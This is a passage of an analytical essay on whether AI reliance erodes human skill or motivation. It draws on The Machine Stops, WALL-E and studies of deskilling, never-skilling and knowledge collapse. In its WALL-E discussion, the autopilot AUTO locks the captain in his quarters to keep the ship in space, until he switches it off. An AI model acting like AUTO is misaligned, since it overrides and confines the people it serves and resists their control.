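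The evidence that the passengers have lost their drive is mixed. The captain would rather tilt his chair slowly forward than stretch for his coffee. But he is upset to find that he has slept through the morning announcements, because making them is "the one thing I get to do on this ship". He winds the artificial sun back from noon to sunrise so that he can make them. Partway through, he notices that everyone is doing exactly what their ancestors did 700 years ago, and his voice falls. He is bored, which suggests that he still wants something the ship doesn't offer. Stanton meant him to seem unchallenged rather than unintelligent, so lack of opportunity may explain much of his behaviour.

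The captain is privately relieved when the plant goes missing and the trip home seems to be off. His curiosity returns almost by accident, when WALL-E shakes his hand and leaves a clump of dirt in it. He has the ship's computer analyse the dirt, hears the word "earth" and asks for a definition, then asks about the sea and keeps asking questions. After meeting WALL-E, a passenger named Mary looks around the ship and exclaims that she didn't know it had a pool. A small interruption revives both characters' curiosity, which would be surprising if their drive had disappeared.

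The captain also overcomes his ignorance quickly. When he first holds a printed manual, he wants to follow the instructions but doesn't know how to use a book. He mistakes the word "manual" for the name "Manuel" and gives the book spoken orders. AUTO then opens the cover for him, and moments later he is reading from it.

In WALL-E, when AUTO tries to keep the ship in space, the captain protests, "I don't want to survive! I want to live!" He later gets out of his chair and switches AUTO off. This shows that he could stand, at least by then, and perhaps he had been able to for years but never had a reason to find out.

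WALL-E's director, Andrew Stanton, told WORLD, a Christian magazine, that he wasn't commenting on obesity. He had imagined a "perpetual vacation" in which people had no reason to grow up and all their relationships had become indirect. In an interview supplied by Disney, Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’* (2008), he gave his premise as "irrational love defeats life's programming", meaning that a random act of love or kindness can free people from routines that keep them apart. On this account, the passengers have mainly stopped reaching out to one another. Vashti has the same problem despite her thousands of acquaintances, and neither case requires a general loss of drive.

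### Why one society recovers and the other dies

The two works end in opposite ways. Vashti asks Kuno whether there is any hope, and he answers, "None for us." He says he has met people living on the surface and expects them to carry on, but he and his mother die when an air-ship crashes into their city. The passengers of the Axiom land on Earth, take their first steps and begin to restore the planet.

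The passengers in WALL-E recover because their machines keep working. The Axiom has looked after them for seven centuries and still functions when they decide to leave, and the robots help them on Earth, so they have a long time to learn, however clumsy they are at first. They had not declined less than the people in The Machine Stops. Vashti can walk, if unsteadily, while the captain begins the film unable to use a book.

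In "The Machine Stops", the communication system fails everywhere at once, and light and air soon fail too, so Vashti's people have no time to adapt. Many thousands die from the shock of silence alone, because they have never been without the Machine's hum. Vashti's door is on a simple hinge, so it still opens without power. She looks out at the crowd in the tunnel, closes the door and sits down to wait for the end. She has nowhere better to go, so it is hard to call this a failure of motivation.

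Both societies also have machinery that hinders escape. The repair equipment hauls Kuno back underground, and the authorities threaten to expel him to what they think is certain death. AUTO locks the captain in his quarters. The captain can defeat AUTO with a switch, but Kuno faces a system that no one person controls and most people worship.

These differences suggest that lost capacity is most dangerous when machines fail suddenly. Lost drive does much of its damage earlier, while the machines still work and people could prepare for a failure but don't. We can't tell from either work whether real societies have a threshold beyond which they can't recover.

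### How writers on AI risk use the two works

Hendrycks and Mazeika use *WALL-E* to illustrate lost know-how, and the cruise ship in Rousse's summary of Russell's book illustrates the same thing. The film's ship, the Axiom, is also a cruise ship, steered by the autopilot AUTO, but its manual and computer still hold the knowledge its people need. The captain starts learning as soon as he becomes curious.

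In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell chose *The Machine Stops* to describe a human race without purpose. In the story, he said, everyone is looked after, nobody has a useful job, and people pass the time with something like online courses and podcasts. This describes Vashti well, but it leaves out the air-ship attendant and the workers who each know a portion of the Machine. It also leaves out the ignorance that makes those workers unable to repair it.

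These writers might do better to swap examples. Hendrycks and Mazeika use WALL-E to illustrate lost know-how, but its passengers mainly lack a reason to act. Russell uses The Machine Stops to illustrate lost purpose, even though lost know-how proves fatal in that story. Russell could fairly reply that people let the knowledge go because they no longer cared about it, and Forster does partly blame humanity's "desire for comfort".

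The Quillette essay comes closer to Stanton's own view of the film. It discusses the film alongside Elon Musk's prediction of a world where "no job is needed" and argues that people whose every need is met by others would lack meaning. It also notes that the filmmakers assume such a society could survive, however unsatisfying it was. That assumption matters because the Axiom's passengers would probably die, as Vashti does, if their ship broke down.

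What the two works can establish is that capacity and drive are separable in imagination. Between them they contain an example of every combination:

| | Underground | On the Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Able and willing | Kuno climbs the shaft after training | The captain leaves his chair and switches AUTO off |
| Able but unwilling | Vashti turns back from a journey she later finds easy | The captain tilts his chair to avoid reaching for his coffee |
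| Willing but unable | People want the Machine mended, but nobody knows how | The captain gives spoken orders to a book |
| Neither | Frail people accept the end of trips to the surface | Passengers who would struggle to walk never think of trying |

None of this shows that any combination is likely, or even physically possible. Stanton's adviser had warned that bone lost in space doesn't come back, yet the passengers walk. After one test screening, Stanton felt that half the audience expected the passengers to fail on Earth and die out after the film ended. Pixar responded by adding an animated sequence to the end credits that continued the story more hopefully.

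## How capacity is lost while people still want to act

At the end of *The Machine Stops*, people want the Machine mended and nobody knows how to mend it. This could happen to real people in three ways. One is deskilling, when a skill fades from disuse. Another is never-skilling, when people never acquire the skill. The third is the loss of the teachers, records and institutions that a society needs to relearn a technique, after which determination may not be enough to recover it.

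Most studies of AI and skill measure how people perform without the machine and treat a poor result as a lack of skill, but few measure how hard people tried. Doctors treating patients and pilots carrying passengers have strong reasons to do well, so a fall in their unaided performance is better evidence of lost capacity than a fall among volunteers paid a flat fee, some of whom stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people who lost access to an AI assistant solved fewer problems and gave up more often.

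### Skills that fade from disuse

Deskilling usually begins while the work is going well. The machine handles the routine cases, so the worker practises less. Her results stay good because the machine produces many of them, so neither she nor her employer notices that her skill is declining. When the machine fails, often on an unusual case, she has to do the hardest version of the task with little recent practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same problem now affects people who supervise AI agents.

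Airline pilots were the standard example long before modern AI, because autopilots do most of the flying on a typical trip. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

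Pilots in a simulator know that someone is watching and that their profession expects them to cope, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for these mistakes. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't show how far anyone had declined. Performance on the mental tasks was also related to how often pilots thought about something else while the automation was flying. A skill might therefore start to decline because people stop paying attention, even if they try hard on the day of the test.

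The most discussed recent case, which *The enrichment paradox* cites, comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021. The clinics used the software on some dates and not others, so doctors who had got used to it still did many procedures without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. The drop persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

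The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and their patients might develop cancer if the doctors missed something. Both facts make the result more serious than a poor score in a laboratory, but it is still hard to say that the doctors lost capacity. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such software become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which mostly describes lost drive. They also argue that the passage of time didn't cause the fall, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months. If so, rapid deskilling is unlikely too.

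Endoscopists do most of their inspection while withdrawing the camera, but the clinics' data did not include withdrawal times, which could have shown whether the doctors spent less time looking. The doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the procedures they did *with* the software, no better than they had managed alone before it arrived. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the software should have made up for it. Perhaps they searched less carefully both with and without the software, or perhaps the patients had changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, partly blamed overreliance on AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre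 Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial has since failed to find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

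| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting odds, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although that estimate is also uncertain.

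Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. A quick recovery could mean that doctors relearn quickly, or that they had kept their skill all along and started trying again. The experienced Norwegians may also have lost little skill to begin with. The software didn't improve their results, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them were reluctant to rely on it, which would have kept them in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

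A case from accounting is less precise but easier to interpret. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system (not an AI one) for more than a decade. When the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their jobs required those tasks, so indifference is an unlikely explanation. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an early paper on the case, calls the deskilling "latent" because it may not be obvious while the system is running.

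Even the accountants had probably stopped paying full attention to the work before the system disappeared. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) traces the loss to complacency among both staff and managers. People who trusted the software paid less attention to what it was doing, checked its output less and did less to keep up their own knowledge, which made them rely on it more. By the end, the accountants wanted to do the work but couldn't, partly because they had come to care less about how it was done.

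### Skills that people never learn

Learners often need to make mistakes and find out why they made them. If a machine supplies the correct answer first, a learner can finish an exercise without facing the difficulty it was meant to teach her to handle. She may still have worked diligently and believe she has learned something.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped to prepare.

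Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. Everyone then took an exam without AI, and the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, so its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam, but using the tutor did no clear harm.

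The exam did not measure effort separately, but the GPT Tutor students also lost their assistant before the exam and their marks didn't suffer much, so losing the AI is unlikely to have simply discouraged the GPT Base group. More probably, many GPT Base students had asked for answers during practice and had not learned the method. Asking for answers may be a way of avoiding effort, but by the time of the exam, trying harder would not have made up for not knowing the method.

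*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller trial with working programmers. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15%. (The paper gives the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without.) The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

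The programmers had little reason to learn, since they received a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could. In an early trial run on another website, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. Some participants in the main trial said afterwards that they had felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. But the lead of the group without AI was widest on quiz questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code, whereas lower effort on the quiz itself would probably have reduced scores on every type of question by a similar amount. The programmers without AI had more practice with errors, because they ran into a median of three while working, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them without AI.

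Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
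| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code took the longest and learned the least. They seem to have kept trying, since they worked for half an hour and sent between 5 and 15 queries, but they left the diagnosis of their errors to the AI. The groups were very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the weaker programmers may have asked for the most repairs. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also links weaker learning to AI help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

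Both trials were short. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of everyday AI use can contain millions of observations but don't measure learning, while the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) partly fills the gap by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had made it onto teams for elite contests that ban AI. This may be because the contests select people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising. The data can't show whether the ordinary users wanted to improve but chose a poor method, or cared less about improving in the first place.

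In medicine, concern about never-skilling still exceeds the evidence for it. Ke and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Nature Medicine* that it happens through three processes, which Cottingham (2026) summarises. Students who get answers from AI may never develop clinical reasoning. They may not learn when to trust a machine's output and when to check it. They may also fail to notice gaps in their own reasoning, so even a conscientious student would not know that she needed more practice. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, describes the concern as "cautious but important". The article by Ke and colleagues is a perspective that proposes a model of the risk, and it does not report a trial in which trainees failed to learn.

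The limited evidence on trainee endoscopists mostly points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) retrospectively studied six endoscopists and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. The inexperienced doctors in Norway did not get worse after using AI either. Polyp detection may be unusually safe to learn with AI because the software marks a spot on the screen and the trainee can see at once what she missed, whereas a system that supplies a finished diagnosis gives her much less to examine.

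### How quickly skills come back

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in the 1880s by timing himself as he memorised lists of meaningless syllables and again as he relearned them later. After a month, relearning took about a fifth less time, a difference he called "savings". Meaningful and well-practised skills tend to last much better than lists of syllables, so a doctor with 28 years of experience should retain far more.

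Savings in relearning can also help distinguish deskilling from never-skilling. Suppose two accountants do equally badly at a task without software, but only one of them used to do it by hand. She should improve faster when both get the same week of practice. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* reports that a company and its accountants used various coping strategies to recover from the disruption of losing automation, though a company can recover by finding a workaround as well as by relearning.

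None of this helps people who never had the skill. They need the full training, and someone to give it. A profession can go from having rusty skills to never having learned them without anyone noticing, as the workers who trained before the machines arrived gradually retire. For the first ten years after a hospital automates a task, most of its staff might need only a refresher, but after forty years none of them would ever have learned to do it.

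### When nobody is left to teach

The third route also begins with retirement. Machines take over the simpler tasks that juniors used to learn on. According to Scientific American, Tapani Rinta-Kahila expects AI to do this and thinks the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well. Having fewer juniors leaves fewer experts a generation later. Colleges drop courses that nobody takes, and the remaining manuals require background knowledge that readers no longer have. People who want the technique then have to reinvent it.

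Joseph Henrich's account of Tasmania is the best-known argument that a society can lose techniques in roughly this way while still valuing them. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools at older Tasmanian sites but not at those of the last few thousand years. When Europeans arrived, the islanders, who may have numbered about 4,000, had no bone tools, fitted winter clothing, fishing nets or boomerangs, all of which people on the mainland had. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich argues that the population was too small and isolated to sustain its more difficult techniques.

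In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then a learner gets lucky or has a good idea and does better. A larger group has more of these exceptions, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when N = e^(α/β − 0.577), where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. With invented values, a simple technique with α/β = 6 needs about 230 learners, while a harder one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,550. A group of 4,000 would keep the simple technique but slowly lose the harder one, however keen its members were to learn.

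Critics dispute both the model and the history. Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), argues that the islanders' tools were adequate for the way they lived, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population size. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), object that people in such societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best practitioner, which removes much of the effect. They also find little archaeological support for the model. If Read is right, Tasmanians stopped making some tools because they no longer had much use for them. Their incentives would have changed, and the case would not be evidence of lost capacity.

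Lack of interest is a much less plausible explanation for the loss of tools among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. According to *The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the group's older members, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They went without these tools for about forty years, although the tools were valuable for getting food in the Arctic. Then Inuit from the area around Baffin Island reached them, and they learned to make the tools again. They did so as soon as someone could teach them, so they had probably wanted the tools all along.

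Modern societies have manuals, videos and simulators, which should make copying more accurate and so reduce α. But for a specialised skill, the N in Henrich's model would be the number of people who still learn and practise it, which can be very small even in a large country. Whatever the starting number, halving it reduces the change in skill per generation by 0.69β. An AI system could also store a technique and teach it to anyone who asked, but this would not help people who needed the technique because the AI had failed.

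## How drive weakens when learning no longer pays

A society can keep its teachers and manuals and still lose a skill because nobody thinks it is worth learning. Stuart Russell fears that AI will make this a general problem. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and said "it's all because you have to". That is about ten years for each of the roughly 100 billion people ever born.

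Russell thinks societies give out grades, accolades and Nobel prizes mostly because they have needed competent people. If machines can do the work, that need disappears, and he thinks the culture that rewards learning might "decay very rapidly" unless people act to prevent it.

The first premise, that people learned because they had to, is partly right. The figure of a trillion person-years measures how long people spent learning, not why, and they spent some of that time on chess openings and dead languages that nobody needed. But Russell's argument requires only that need sustained most of the learning that keeps a civilisation running. That is easy to believe of tax law and sewage engineering, but harder of astronomy.

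Russell also doubts that curiosity would replace need, because he thinks scientific curiosity is a product of culture. His evidence is that children who grow up in the wild without human company don't speak, write poetry or try to learn physics. This is weak evidence about drive, because a child without language lacks the capacity to study physics, whether or not she wants to. Babies also handle and test new objects long before anyone rewards them for it.

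It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people may be born ready to explore, while culture directs them towards physics and keeps them at it through years of dull practice. This claim is enough to support Russell's worry, because curiosity without that guidance, like Vashti's in *The Machine Stops*, may never lead to useful skills.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) notes that newborns lack adult preferences, and he thinks they probably acquire some of them by absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of the people around them. If so, a love of learning could outlast its usefulness for a while, since children would still see adults studying. It would fade as each generation saw less studying, which suggests a slower decline than the one he feared in the interview.

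Katie Forster (2026), in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, reports Russell's view that younger people are pushing back against machines that take over "all cognitive functions". This is only his impression, and students who resent AI can still use it for their homework.

### When a skill is worth learning

Russell's argument depends on how people weigh the costs and benefits of learning. As a simple rule, a person learns a skill if

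added value + enjoyment and standing > cost

Added value is what a person gains from having a skill, compared with what she could get without it. Standing is the respect the skill earns her, and cost covers time, money and effort.

Suppose a skill has an added value of 150 to a person, the enjoyment and standing it brings are worth 30, and the burden of learning it is 100. Learning is worthwhile because the total benefit of 180 exceeds the burden. Then an AI system offers nine tenths of the added value almost free. The skill now adds only 15, which brings the total benefit to 45, so she doesn't learn it.

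With these numbers, learning stops being worthwhile once the AI supplies more than about 53% of the value. Someone who gets 90 from enjoyment and standing would keep learning even if the AI supplied nine tenths. AI can also strengthen the motive to learn, by making expertise more valuable for checking its output or by making the skill easier to learn. But even if a tutor halved the effort to 50, learning still wouldn't be worthwhile for the first learner, who now gains only 45.

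Expectations matter too, because students put in the effort years before they get most of the reward. In the Tech Policy Press essay, recent graduate Evan Liu describes mastering a subject as a "wager" that the future will reward it. Suppose the learner in the example thinks AI might remove nine tenths of the skill's value by the time she graduates. If she puts the chance above about 59%, the expected reward is no longer worth the effort, even if the AI never arrives.

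In all these cases the learner wants the same things as before. She would enjoy the skill as much and finds studying no more unpleasant, and only her incentive to learn has weakened. If the machine disappears, the added value returns to 150 and learning is worth the effort again, although she will still need years to catch up.

Changed wants are harder to reverse than changed rewards. Suppose that after years of ease, the felt burden of studying doubles to 200. Removing the machine brings the benefits back to 180, which is no longer enough. This is a loss of drive in the full sense. An employer or government could tell whether wants or only rewards have changed by restoring the old reward, for example with a bonus for qualifying, and seeing whether people start to learn again.

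Over a generation, weaker incentives to learn could change what people want. A mother who stops studying because it no longer benefits her may remember enjoying it, but her son sees only an adult who never studies and, on Russell's account of how children form preferences, may not come to want to study himself. Using AI may also make people less willing to work without it, regardless of what they would gain.

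### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, apply similar reasoning to a whole society. Their model, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divides knowledge into two kinds. A doctor needs general knowledge of diseases and specific knowledge of the patient in front of her. The model makes five main assumptions:

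- Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge.
- The same effort produces both, so a doctor who works through a hard case also adds a little to medicine.
- Everyone shares the general knowledge, so no individual gains noticeably from adding to it, and people ignore that benefit when they decide how hard to work.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- AI gives advice about the specific case and, in the main version, adds nothing to general knowledge.

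Each person makes more effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained. In simplified notation, effort e satisfies

e^(α−1) = k · G(X) · g(s + λe + τ)

The left side is the burden of a little more effort, and α sets how steeply that burden rises. On the right, X is the stock of general knowledge, and G(X) is the chance that a person's general understanding is accurate enough. The bracket adds up her information about the case: what she knew already (s), what she learns by effort (λe) and what the AI supplies (τ). The function g is the benefit of slightly more information, which shrinks as the total grows. The constant k scales the reward.

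More accurate AI therefore reduces effort, because a person who already has good advice gains little by working the case out herself. A smaller stock of general knowledge also reduces effort, because specific knowledge is then less useful. The stock in the next period is

X′ = 1 / (D + 1/(X + cIe))

where D is how fast the world changes, c is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and I is the number of people who pool what they learn. When AI improves, people make less effort, the stock shrinks, and the smaller stock discourages effort further.

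Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α−1). At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by about a third. When very little general knowledge (X) is left, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, effort shrinks faster than the amount required, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

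When the elasticity is below 4, better AI lowers the stock of general knowledge to a new stable level. When it is above 4, a society that starts with enough knowledge can keep much of it while AI is only moderately accurate, but one that starts below a threshold loses it all. Once AI passes a certain accuracy, every society in the model loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with.

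Acemoglu and colleagues find that, under a technical condition on what people know at the start, long-run welfare first rises and then falls as AI gets more accurate. This holds even at low elasticities, where welfare approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit. They suggest that a government could suspend AI advice until knowledge recovers and then cap the AI's accuracy. Better pooling of what people learn always helps in the main version of the model. According to an MIT Stone Center summary, learning is "sticky" in professions with mandatory training, where AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it.

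People's preferences stay the same throughout the model, so weaker incentives alone can cause the collapse. Incentives to learn normally recover when AI is removed, but the model includes an exception. If general knowledge has already fallen below the threshold that applies without AI, the incentives remain too weak to rebuild it, and the decline continues.

People in the model, though, put effort into learning only to make better decisions, not because they enjoy it. If they also got even a small, constant enjoyment from the effort, they would make some effort at any level of knowledge, and the stock of knowledge could not fall to zero. It might still become very small, since people who respond strongly to incentives would make little effort for a small pleasure.

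The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already false in mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an August 2026 result on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain special points of a function all lie on one line. An unreleased Anthropic model proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from about 42% in the best earlier proof. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include AI discoveries, these stop general knowledge from vanishing, but more accurate AI advice still reduces both human effort and the stock of knowledge. They also find that even if AI helps people pool what they know, knowledge still dwindles as AI advice becomes very accurate, provided the pooling doesn't improve too quickly.

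Critics have questioned other assumptions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical, its generations don't overlap, and its people all have the same preferences. Differences in preference matter because a few enthusiasts might keep a subject going after most people had given it up. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on. They expect it to vary between fields and to be lower where professional norms, curiosity or formal obligations keep people learning. They also argue that workers might put the effort AI saves them into harder problems. If that work added enough to shared knowledge, the model's main mechanism would fail.

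The best-known field evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with regions that had restricted access. Programmers may have been making less effort, or they may have been doing the same thinking in private chats. In the second case, other programmers could still lose access to the answers, but there would be no loss of drive.

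### What thirteen engineering students said

Expectancy-value theory, a standard account of motivation in education, divides a learner's decision into expectancy, value and cost. Expectancy is her belief that she can succeed, which is close to what psychologists call self-efficacy. The theory distinguishes three kinds of value. Intrinsic value is enjoyment, attainment value is what the task means for her identity, and utility value is its usefulness for her goals.

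Tran, Harper and Price (2026), in *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, used the theory to interview 13 engineering students on an introductory programming course at a large American public university. The course provided its own AI assistant and allowed some uses of AI, and ten of the students also used outside tools such as ChatGPT. Each interview lasted about half an hour and covered the parts of the theory in turn:

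| Part of the theory | What students said | Number of students |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy | Their confidence seemed to depend on having AI | 5 |
| Intrinsic value | Work felt like less of an accomplishment when they used AI | 8 |
| Attainment value | None said AI had changed their values or identity | 0 |
| Utility value | They doubted that homework was worth the time | 6 |
| | They doubted that programming skills would keep their value | 6 |
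| | They still thought programming knowledge essential | 7 |
| Cost | Effort felt less worthwhile because AI could do the task | 6 |
| | AI relieved the frustration of being stuck | 5 |

Cost was the part students described most consistently. One student who found coding exciting said it was "kind of demoralizing" to spend so long on something AI could do in seconds. Expectancy-value theory counts giving up an alternative as a cost, while in the simple rule above, the same alternative lowers the added value. In both cases, the effort becomes harder to justify even if the student enjoys it as much as before.

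Twelve of the 13 both valued learning through effort and felt drawn to let AI reduce that effort. Seven kept their AI use within limits that fitted their values, for example by consulting AI only after trying the problem themselves. The other five used it in ways they thought conflicted with their values. The thirteenth was uninterested in the coursework for reasons unrelated to AI.

Weaker incentives explain these answers better than a change in what the students wanted. Even the eight who reported less satisfaction were mostly describing work they had done with AI, and one of the heaviest users still felt good when she solved a problem herself. Her confidence had suffered more than her satisfaction. She said she would probably fail the course without AI, and wondered, "Do I know this, or is it just AI doing it for me?" She may have been right to worry about her capacity.

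Tran and colleagues conclude that the seven participants who limited their AI use had better strategies rather than stronger values. But they also report that all seven treated effort as a personal value, while the heavier users cared about learning but didn't see it as part of their identity. Stronger values may therefore have helped, as may experience, since several of the seven had programmed before and most of the heavier users were beginners.

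Classmates' use of AI also affected the incentive to work. One student complained that people who used AI could get higher grades than she did with less effort. Another said he would be much more inclined to use it if 90% of the class did, but he estimated that 50% did and felt no such pressure. Each student who switches to AI may make honest effort less rewarding for the rest, even if nobody's attitude to learning has changed.

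The sample is small, and students volunteered for a little extra credit. The recruitment material mentioned AI, and students who had stopped caring about the course were probably less likely to volunteer. The interviewers also showed everyone a one-minute video of AI writing code, which may have made AI seem more important to their motivation. Tran and colleagues interviewed each student only once and relied on what students said about themselves, so they can't show that AI caused any change. They also warn against using the counts to estimate how common these attitudes are.

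### Enrolment, study time and junior jobs

Enrolment and study time would test Russell's prediction more directly, because they measure what people do. But either can fall without any loss of drive. Students who leave computer science for nursing, for example, have moved to a skill that AI has devalued less, whereas Russell's argument implies that learning will fall in all subjects, including nursing. Students may also study less because AI tutors have made each hour more productive, so researchers would need to compare study time with what students can do unaided.

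Students can also shift their effort from homework to revision. The student who wondered what she really knew said that AI made her want to understand the concepts only when a test was coming. She then studied more than she probably needed to because she wanted to be sure that the knowledge was hers. Records of her study time would show fewer hours of homework and more of revision.

Junior researchers are an example of how AI could weaken the incentive to learn even where knowledge becomes more important. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a topic or a field but no scientific ideas, and within weeks the agents produced more research than the two researchers could review. The two conclude that learning is now "needed more and rewarded less". People need deep knowledge to judge what agents produce, but they can get results without it.

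When agents do the simpler tasks, a newcomer must learn more before she can contribute anything they can't. Learning therefore takes more effort, and its reward is more distant and less certain. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that this trend is older than AI agents. In the late twentieth century, inventors' age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. An experienced researcher has already done most of this learning and can use the same agents to do more.

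Employment figures show a similar division between newcomers and experienced workers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study, using data to September 2025, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 16% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to language models, while employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in those occupations grew by more than 8%. A second study, of 62 million workers, found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because those firms hired more slowly, while senior employment kept rising.

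Neither study covers researchers or can establish that AI caused the difference. They also measure jobs rather than willingness to learn. A graduate whom nobody hires loses a chance to practise, but she may want to learn as much as ever. If a shortage of junior jobs lasts, though, students may expect less from training and stop choosing it.

Some evidence suggests that learning may still pay. In earlier experiments on short writing and consulting tasks, the weakest performers gained most from an AI assistant, which could make a junior more attractive to employers. Gusev and Bernal Neira also raise the possibility that cheaper research could increase the demand for researchers because many more questions would become worth asking, much as more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Three students in the programming course argued that AI made programming knowledge more valuable,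 and one said that people need to understand the basic concepts to use AI to program better.

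## How working with AI changes the willingness to work without it

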